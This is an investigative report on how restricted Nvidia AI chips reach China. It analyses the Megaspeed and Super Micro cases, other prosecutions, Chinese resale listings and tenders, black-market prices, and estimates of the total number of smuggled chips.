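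An end-use check is an official visit to confirm that exported goods are being used where and how the buyer declared. This one seems to have been at Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says the chips never entered the country. The agents could question Alice Huang there but not count servers. Megaspeed says BIS has inspected it several times, so agents may have visited the data centres on other occasions.

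Nvidia's no-sell decision may not have stopped the supply. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, and he has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), published by the conservative news site RedState. His claim has some support in the records, which show that Speedmatrix placed an $804 million order for GB300s in July 2025, a month after the decision, though an order does not prove delivery.

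It took BIS another 17 months to blacklist the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted this for months and blamed Commerce for the delay. He also asked whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The listing also covers Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex. Officials will presume denial when they review licence applications for exports to all seven companies, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Under that wording, BIS does not have to show that any chip reached China. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists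 Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

### Denials, Singapore's findings and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed gave its fullest reply in a statement on 23 December 2025, quoted in ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). The company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it, and that there was "no evidence of any violations concerning the illicit transfer of chips". Nvidia also says its own inquiry found no diversion. Neither denial includes a count that would account for the 50,000 chips. The American agencies have not cleared Megaspeed. In a joint statement, they promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the statement identifies no charges and no particular goods.

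Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its servers and whether those sent to Malaysia went on to another country. The authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing shipments. Two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington had cooperated little. The Singaporean authorities did not find enough evidence to charge Huang, let her go and barred her from returning, The Korea Times reports. Singapore's home affairs ministry has denied investigating her alleged links to Chinese intelligence, which some accounts misreported as a denial that it had investigated her at all. US officials suspect her of spying, an allegation Beijing calls groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed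 Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. In his prepared statement, quoted in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Nvidia had insisted for years that its products had no black market, and Huang once said its largest systems were too big to smuggle.

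Huang's two positions are compatible, since a chip can reach China without Nvidia having broken the law. But he also said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them, and the legal definition of "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of diversion. Nvidia points out that it stopped selling to Megaspeed without a formal government order. At the public Senate hearing on 3 December, Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

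Huang's House interview did little to explain the missing chips. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped the sales. The sales records that Commerce requested in May 2025 should at least show how many chips Megaspeed bought.

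## The Super Micro prosecution: comparing orders with data centre capacity

American prosecutors have not said what happened to Megaspeed's missing chips, but they have described where a similar order went. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro, the Californian server builder, and two other men with sending servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Moolenaar (2026) said in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* that this would be the largest export control violation in American history. The Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, which would need roughly 100 megawatts of electricity to run, but the data centre it had announced was far smaller.

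### What prosecutors allege

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the co-founder, who also sat on Super Micro's board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told executives at the intermediary what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to the intermediary in Southeast Asia. The intermediary allegedly had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

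The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of those servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The amount diverted is therefore between the two figures, though many press accounts give only the larger one.

Super Micro's compliance staff had become suspicious long before the charges. They paused shipments in October 2024 after a rapid rise in sales, and again briefly in April 2025. For an audit that August, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working "dummy" servers from a stock of thousands. Several days later, the Commerce Department asked Super Micro to hold all shipments to the customer. Before a Commerce inspection in December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing some of the same dummy servers. Prosecutors say the two men loosened serial number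 stickers with a hair dryer and moved them.

The indictment identifies the intermediary only as "Company-1". People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that it is OBON, a little-known Bangkok company, and that some of the servers went to Alibaba (The Star, *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

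Import records provide some independent support for the identification. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause and rose steeply in April and May 2025, when prosecutors say the $510 million of servers went to China. The rise also fits the general rush before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline, so the earlier fall is stronger evidence.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he did so under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Accounts of Chang's status differ. The Justice Department called him a fugitive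 in March, Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, and Constantin wrote in October that he had not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's part in it or how much of the $2.5 billion went to China.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said in May that nobody at the company was involved apart from those named in the indictment. In August the company said that none of its current top managers had known of the scheme and that it was cooperating with the investigation, according to Constantin.

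An investor reading Super Micro's accounts would probably not have noticed the customer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that it accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, and listed American companies generally have to disclose a customer only when it brings in at least 10%.

### From dollars to megawatts

Prosecutors have not published a chip count, so the power check has to start from server prices, which are available from two other criminal cases. In January 2024 a Californian company ordered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or $282,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that a Taiwanese indictment values 74 servers with Blackwell chips at nearly $40 million, or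 about $540,000 each.

According to Nvidia's specifications, its own eight-chip servers use at most 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and about 14.3 kilowatts with B200s, a Blackwell model. An H200 server uses about as much power as an H100 server. Super Micro's versions should be similar. The indictment mentions H100s, H200s and B200s but not how many of each, so the table shows the two extremes.

| | All H100 servers | All Blackwell servers |
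|---|---|---|
| Price per server | $282,000 | $540,000 |
| Servers for $2.5 billion | 8,900 | 4,600 |
| Chips | 71,000 | 37,000 |
| Power of the servers | 90 MW | 66 MW |
| With 30% more for cooling and losses | 118 MW | 86 MW |

The number of chips nearly doubles between the columns, but the power changes by only about a third, because Blackwell servers cost more and draw more power. An analyst who knows only the value of an order can therefore estimate its power demand more accurately than its chip count.

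The same prices help explain a discrepancy in the Justice Department's statement, in which an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers" although prosecutors allege thousands of replicas. The $510 million would buy about 940 Blackwell servers or 1,800 H100 servers, so the official may have meant only the spring 2025 shipments.

OBON's plans were public. In May 2024 OneAsia (2024), a data centre operator, announced that OBON would install "multiple 4K supercomputing clusters" of H100s at its site in northern Bangkok, with a throughput of 16,000 petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. Nvidia advertises a top speed of nearly four petaflops for an H100, so the throughput corresponds to about 4,000 chips, which is presumably what "4K" means. One such cluster has about 500 servers and draws 5 megawatts before cooling. Structure Research's *OBON partners with OneAsia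 for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* (2024) calls the contract "multi-megawatt", which fits a few such clusters.

If OBON built three, they would draw about 16 megawatts, between a sixth and a quarter of what the whole order needed. No reasonable error in the prices or server specifications would explain the difference.

The check would not have flagged the first orders, though. The customer bought nearly $100 million of servers in the quarter to June 2024, equivalent to about 350 H100 servers drawing 3.6 megawatts, which is a sensible purchase for a company filling its first cluster. If it was buying H100 servers, its total orders would have exceeded the capacity of three clusters at about $430 million. Even if all the servers it bought in spring 2025 were Blackwells, it had probably exceeded that capacity by mid-May, ten months before the indictment.

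Comparing the order with capacity across Thailand is less conclusive. The Nation's *ETIX Launches Thailand's First Next-Gen GPU Systems, Paving Way for AI Boom* describes a Bangkok campus with 28 megawatts of capacity for computers, and OBON's servers would have filled two or three campuses that size. Thailand had more than 60 data centres in November 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. If they averaged 5 megawatts, a figure invented for illustration, the country would have had 300 megawatts, much of it already in use. Finding room for 66 to 90 megawatts of new AI servers in 2025 would have been very hard but not clearly impossible.

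### What the power check needs

Comparing orders with data centre capacity requires knowing both. Outsiders had OneAsia's announcement and could buy OBON's import records, but they learned the $2.5 billion total only from the indictment. Super Micro knew the size of the orders and seems to have asked about the customer's data centre capacity. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that the conspirators produced false lease agreements to suggest that the customer had enough capacity. They also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and the customer allegedly paid for an auditor's entertainment. Calling the landlord might have exposed the false leases, but the electricity bill would have been a better check because replica servers draw no power.

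Nvidia says it also checks whether customers have the power to run their chips. Gregory Allen, then a researcher at CSIS, told the New York Times that Nvidia executives had assured him of this in spring 2025 and claimed that their checks made smuggling impossible. The $510 million of servers allegedly went to China that same spring.

The analyst also has to know whether the buyer will use the servers itself. An honest reseller may own no data centre, in which case the analyst has to compare its orders with its customers' data centre capacity. A person familiar with Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that OBON helped to create, told Bloomberg that OBON was one of several suppliers of Siam AI's servers. Siam AI had announced at least two other computing facilities. Its chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, previously ran OBON, but says that he left when he launched Siam AI and that Siam AI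 was not involved in any smuggling.

Nvidia responds to such comparisons by saying that a start-up may order servers before its buildings are ready. This is often true, especially when chips are scarce or a new rule is about to take effect, but it is a weaker explanation for an order of this size. If servers lose their value evenly over five years, $2.5 billion worth of them lose about $42 million for every month they sit unused. A buyer willing to bear that cost should at least have a large building under way, and such projects are hard to hide. One 100-megawatt campus near Bangkok needed an $880 million loan, the largest ever for a Thai data centre, according to Bloomberg's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026). TechNode Global reported the project's government approval and its planned opening in late 2026. An investigator can therefore test the start-up explanation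 by looking for the loan, the building permit and the grid connection.

The check is nearly useless for small orders. The 27 H100 servers in the Californian case need less than 0.3 megawatts, and the 74 Blackwell servers in the Taiwanese case need about 1 megawatt. Many commercial data centres could house either order. A smuggler could also split a $2.5 billion order among 50 front companies, each needing only about 2 megawatts, though each company would then have to pass the seller's other checks.

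### Other prosecutions

The Californian order is part of the Earthmade case. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say Lui told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore and used freight companies there to send the servers on to China. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies do not normally pay for other people's servers. The Los Angeles Times could not reach Lui for comment, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

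In the Texas relabelling case, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, smugglers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand before export. The participants exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said Hsu and the company had received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China.

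A Florida group allegedly used a sham property company as a front. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that prosecutors traced 400 A100s to China and said law enforcement had stopped two later shipments of newer chips.

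In another case, a seller's checks worked. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers for China through fake customers in Thailand. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance controls blocked the sale. The group then tried to order 500 more, but that deal also failed. English's lawyer declined to comment, and Kelly did not respond to Gerut's request.

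Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over the 74 servers, which reportedly contained B300s, the later Blackwell model. The defendants include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees in Taiwan, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). In a text message seen by the New York Times, one defendant asked the driver to bring a forklift, although Jensen Huang had said such systems were too big to smuggle. Singapore police had arrested three men in February 2025, accusing them of making false representations about Nvidia technology shipped to Malaysia.

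Each delay in the table runs from the first dated order or shipment to the public charges. Where there is no account of how investigators learned of a scheme, the second column gives the earliest known warning, if any.

| Case | What exposed it, or the earliest known warning | Delay | What could have shown it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Compliance staff noticed a jump in sales in 2024 | 11 months for the spring 2025 shipments; almost 2 years for the first purchases | Orders too large for the customer's data centre |
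| Earthmade | An email told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone to China | 32 months | Payments from shipping companies |
| Texas | Unclear | 14 months | Payments from China to a small exporter |
| Florida | Unclear | 13 months | A property company buying AI chips |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | A seller's compliance controls | 29 months | The seller caught it at the time of the order |
| Taiwan | Unclear | About a year at most, given the B300's release date | A return visit to the declared site |

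Several of the missed signs were in bank records and order files, which outsiders cannot see. The oddest item is the Earthmade email, which suggests that a Malaysian official had been asking about the servers more than two years before the American charges.

### Why prosecuted cases are a poor sample

US authorities count 17 defendants in six investigations. These cases differ from uncharged schemes in several ways, so they are not a representative sample of the whole trade.

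Prosecutors need a defendant they can reach and a link to the United States. Most of the people charged in the American cases lived there, and many of the goods came from American sellers. If a Malaysian reseller buys servers from a Taiwanese factory and sells them to a customer in Shenzhen, the sale may break American law, but no one involved has to enter the United States. Prosecutors also need proof of what the defendants knew, and careless people leave more of it. For example, investigators obtained a message in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly to delete a mention of Chinese buyers from his draft sales pitch.

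Large schemes are more likely to come to light than small ones. Suppose each shipment has an independent 2% chance of leading investigators to the group behind it. The chance that they find a group after n shipments is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 5 shipments and 87% for 100. The average prosecuted group would then be much larger than the average group.

The total value also depends heavily on one case. The Super Micro, Earthmade and Texas cases together involve about $3 billion, and Super Micro accounts for 84% of it. If prosecutors had needed another year to charge Liaw, the total at the end of 2026 would have been under $500 million. If the Super Micro figure included only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025, the total would be just under $1 billion. The total should not include the $170 million from the Zheng case, because those servers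 never shipped.

Recent smuggling is mostly missing from the table. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates quoted by Gerut, says most such investigations take years. The delays in the table probably understate the usual wait, because a scheme that began in 2025 and takes three years to charge will not appear until 2028. The cases brought so far therefore overrepresent A100s and H100s and underrepresent Blackwells. They do not include Megaspeed, which has been under investigation since 2024.

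The number of cases also depends on how hard the government looks for them. Bloomberg counted five American chip diversion cases between August 2025 and March 2026. Gerut reports that Congress gave BIS another $44 million to fight illegal exports, and that the administration wants to double the number of export control staff. More agents should produce more prosecutions even if smuggling stays the same or falls.

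## What buyers in China reveal: resale listings, tenders and data centre plans

The prosecutions mostly cover people American or Taiwanese authorities could reach. Buyers and dealers in China have less reason to hide, because selling restricted chips is not illegal there. Dealers advertise online, universities publish their tenders, and companies file plans for data centres.

All of these records are weaker evidence than seeing a chip installed. A tender or data centre plan shows an intention to buy, a listing is an offer to sell, and a signed contract is a promise that the seller may not keep. Suppose a university publishes a tender for a server with eight H200s, three dealers advertise the same server, and the university signs a contract with one of them. An analyst who adds up the tender, the listings and the contract will count 40 chips when there are at most eight.

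### Listings on Chinese marketplaces

The best-known count of offers is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. On three online marketplaces, CNAS found 132 listings in China for controlled chips, many with photographs. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of separate cards. That implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

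If all 132 listings had matched the average for cards, the total would have been about 53,000 chips, or about 158,000 at the average for servers. Both averages come only from sellers who gave a number, and a few exaggerated claims could have raised them. Brokers also advertise stock they don't own. If each batch appeared in three listings, the real stock was closer to 33,000.

The count could also be too low. CNAS did not search every marketplace, and it measured stock on one date instead of sales over a year. For example, a dealer who sells and restocks 400 cards every two months would sell 2,400 a year.

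A Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. This does not confirm the CNAS figure, because the founder's estimate covered all H100s in the country, while CNAS counted those for sale.

Reporters have tried to check such offers by contacting the sellers. Epoch AI reports that The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and was in direct contact with 25, and that The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses these counts in its national estimate.

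In November 2026, sellers in Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, quoted Washington Post reporters $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The reporters saw some less powerful Nvidia cards but could not verify that the B300 servers were in stock, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. The Insider's *WP* reports that dealers showed the servers only after prepayment. People familiar with the trade warned that many sellers advertising B300s on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

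### University tenders and contracts

Contracts are better evidence than listings because a named buyer has agreed to pay. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), bought by universities and research institutions in contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. The chips were often part of large orders, and many of the suppliers were regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

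At least one of the published examples is a request to buy rather than a purchase. One state research institute had awarded a contract for four A100s, but Shanghai Maritime University had only issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. If C4ADS counted that tender, 12 of the 56 chips in its total had only been requested.

A contract also doesn't show that the chip arrived, or when it entered China. Some dealers may be reselling A100s and A800s that Nvidia sold there before BIS restricted them. An H200 is stronger evidence of circumvention because it came out after the controls began and hardly any licensed ones have been delivered.

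In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan from a little-known Chinese supplier. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Reuters found a record of the purchase. The university has been on the Entity List since 2001, so BIS would normally refuse a licence. Neither the university nor Nvidia responded to Reuters.

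Bloomberg had earlier found at least seven universities with military links, including this one, seeking access to H200s. It could not tell whether any had succeeded and found no evidence of export violations, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. Nvidia dismissed the idea that China's armed forces would depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and told Bloomberg that the country had more than enough chips of its own. Reuters later found that Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school had awarded two rental contracts in January, each for access to servers with eight H200s, which may have been outside China.

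Procurement records probably miss far more chips than they wrongly include. C4ADS says its total almost certainly understates the trade, because it covers about six months and counts only chips that the documents name. Private AI companies, which need the most chips, do not have to publish tenders. Some public buyers also avoid Nvidia's name. According to Live in the Future's account of a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, several universities asked in late 2025 for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, which only the H200 offered. A search for "H200" would have missed those tenders.

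Broader searches find more procurement records but do not necessarily reveal more chips. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that 23 of the more than 120 Chinese firms Nvidia lists as partners had won bids to supply blacklisted or military-linked organisations since 2022. Not all of those deals included Nvidia products, and a winning bid does not prove delivery. Nvidia said companies are free to join its partner network and that joining does not mean they receive products from it. These studies use overlapping public records, so their counts should not be added together.

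### Planned data centres in western China

Bloomberg's July 2025 study covers the most chips but offers the weakest evidence that anyone had them. Its reporters read investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 planned data centres in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The Decoder reports that the companies expected to use more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 of these were for a single state-owned complex in Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang.

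In one of the more specific plans, the energy company Nyocor intended to install 250 H100 servers in its first phase and lease them to Infinigence AI, a computing start-up. The documents did not explain how any of the companies would get the chips. Bloomberg confirmed that a data centre was under construction near Yiwu, but this does not show that chips have arrived. The headline of the Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* presents the planned chips as already bought, although the article says only that they were scheduled for installation.

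The plans also called for far more chips than China had by some estimates. According to a transcript in Climateer Investing's *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025), two senior Biden administration officials thought China had about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips, less than a quarter of the number planned, though most people Bloomberg spoke to said there was no agreed estimate. Nvidia warned that smuggled products are a poor basis for an efficient data centre, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

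Companies had a reason to exaggerate, since local authorities were offering free electricity quotas and operating subsidies. But the study covered only two regions, and a company that had already arranged for a smuggler might have left the chip's name out of its application. Electricity use could later help show whether the planned chips were installed. Based on the server specifications from the Super Micro case, the chips planned for the Yiwu complex would need about 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. Low consumption a few years later would show that most of them had never been installed. High consumption would be harder to interpret, because the operator could have installed Huawei chips instead.

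### The Financial Times' billion dollars of sales

The Financial Times used evidence much closer to actual deliveries. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people directly involved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. It concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) explains that the total is an estimate based on the contracts, not a count of delivered servers.

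An eight-chip B200 server was selling for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy 2,000 to 2,400 servers with 16,000 to 19,000 chips. Epoch AI, which assumes that only 55% were B200s, estimates about 24,000 chips. One Chinese company, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million, or the price of 800 to 950 B200 servers.

The $1 billion figure could count some servers twice, because the distributors sold to firms that supply data centres, which would have resold them. It also leaves out any deals the newspaper did not learn about. According to DealStreetAsia, Nvidia responded that data centres built from smuggled products are inefficient both technically and financially, because the company supports only authorised products.

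Some of these servers may be among the $510 million worth that, according to the Super Micro indictment, went to China in spring 2025. Epoch AI notes that Super Micro's products came up repeatedly in the Financial Times report but that the overlap is unknown. The overlap could be large. The newspaper found that B200 servers cost about 50% more in China than in the United States, and at that markup the servers in the indictment would have sold for about $765 million, or three quarters of the newspaper's total.

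### What black-market prices can show

The premium is the percentage by which the price in China exceeds the price elsewhere. It covers the smuggler's costs and risks, and it reflects scarcity. Buyers pay it even though Nvidia will not service the machine. The table gives reported prices for an eight-chip server.

| Date | Model | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
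| Mid-2025 | B200 | $420,000 to $490,000 | Not given | About 50% |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 82% |
| Mid-2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 100% to 175% |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | About $3 million | $500,000 to $1.2 million | 150% to 500% |

The figures for late 2025 and April 2026 come from Reuters, in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, relays the mid-2026 price from the Financial Times and gives the lower US figure. The highest US figure for November comes from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which repeats a South China Morning Post report.

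Much of the uncertainty in the last row comes from the American price, which depends on who built the server. The yuan price, which doesn't depend on the American one, rose from about 4 million to 22 million in a year, so the increase is real even if the size of the premium is uncertain. Most of these are still asking prices, though, and dealers can quote any price when they have nothing in stock.

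The premium seems to have fallen between mid and late 2025. Smuggling may have become easier, which would mean more smuggled chips. Buyers may instead have expected more legal supply, since the US government had agreed to license the H20 again, or demand may have weakened because Beijing was discouraging Nvidia purchases. Either would mean fewer smuggled chips. The fall also may not be real, because the two figures are for different models and come from different newspapers.

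The 2026 increase is easier to explain, though it has several causes. Reuters' sources mentioned the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March, strong demand for computing and uncertainty over the H200. By mid-2026, Chinese customs had also frozen shipments of legally approved chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The price of a server with five-year-old A100s had roughly tripled to as much as 600,000 yuan.

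In November BIS restricted remote access, and Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. These measures made smuggling harder, but they also increased demand for chips inside China, because companies that had been renting in Malaysia needed another source. Sales should fall if reduced supply caused the price rise and grow if higher demand did. Dealers reported shortages, and one in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had "long been out of stock", which suggests that reduced supply was at least part of the cause.

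The new rule may also have made smuggling more tempting. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale afterwards. A server cost $550,000 in the United States and $3 million in China, and the gap that smugglers and dealers could capture had widened from about $70,000 in late 2025 to almost $2.5 million. But a dealer named Wu told the Washington Post that demand becomes very low once prices rise beyond a certain point.

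Even a large premium does not prove that computing power is scarce. CNAS describes a 2024 order for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, about 42% more than the Californian company in the Earthmade case paid in January 2024. Yet in September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Some buyers were evidently paying extra to own chips while others had spare capacity to rent out.

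### DeepSeek and other developers

An AI model trained in China is weak evidence of smuggling, because its developer may have used lawful chips or rented chips abroad. DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days of continuous work. Nvidia had sold H800s to China lawfully, but the report covers only one training run, so it does not rule out DeepSeek having other chips.

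A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about its chips. In December 2025 The Information reported an allegation that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres abroad, waited for the inspections, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this and called such smuggling far-fetched. No court has ruled on either allegation.

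DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Other developers have made similar complaints. These complaints suggest that the controls hurt developers, but they are weak evidence about smuggling, since a company with 10,000 smuggled chips may still want 100,000 more. Developers also have reasons to understate how many chips they have, to look efficient and to avoid American sanctions. Reuters' sources said many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books because of the sanctions risk.

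CNAS found that developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips. The sample includes only models whose hardware is publicly known, so it would probably miss a developer that was hiding smuggled chips. The other 20 could have been trained on A100s bought before the controls, on H800s, or on rented chips. *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* (The Economist) describes Chinese companies leasing capacity in Malaysia, where operators insist they comply with American rules and do not serve blacklisted customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia began limiting this trade in November 2026 with a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers.

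Some companies are also moving to Huawei. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that in April 2026 several of China's biggest technology firms were scrambling to buy Huawei's chips after a new AI model provided evidence that the chips could perform very well. The shift could reduce demand for smuggled chips, but Huawei cannot easily replace Nvidia at scale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

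Beijing's policy makes all these signs harder to interpret. The government has urged companies to avoid the H20, blocked AI companies from buying H200s, and offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to buyers of domestic chips, according to *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. Low legal imports therefore do not show that Chinese companies no longer want Nvidia's chips. Some may buy smuggled chips because the government has blocked the legal supply, and then hide the purchase from both Beijing and Washington. If China let licensed H200s in, black-market prices would probably fall even if smuggling had become no easier.

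## Estimating the total number of smuggled chips

Several groups have tried to estimate the total number of smuggled chips from indictments, tenders and resale listings, each of which covers only part of the trade. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

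Epoch AI combined two estimates of the total number of smuggled chips. For the diversion estimate, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, then allowed for cases nobody has found. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The two estimates should roughly agree because a smuggled chip normally has to be both diverted and resold.

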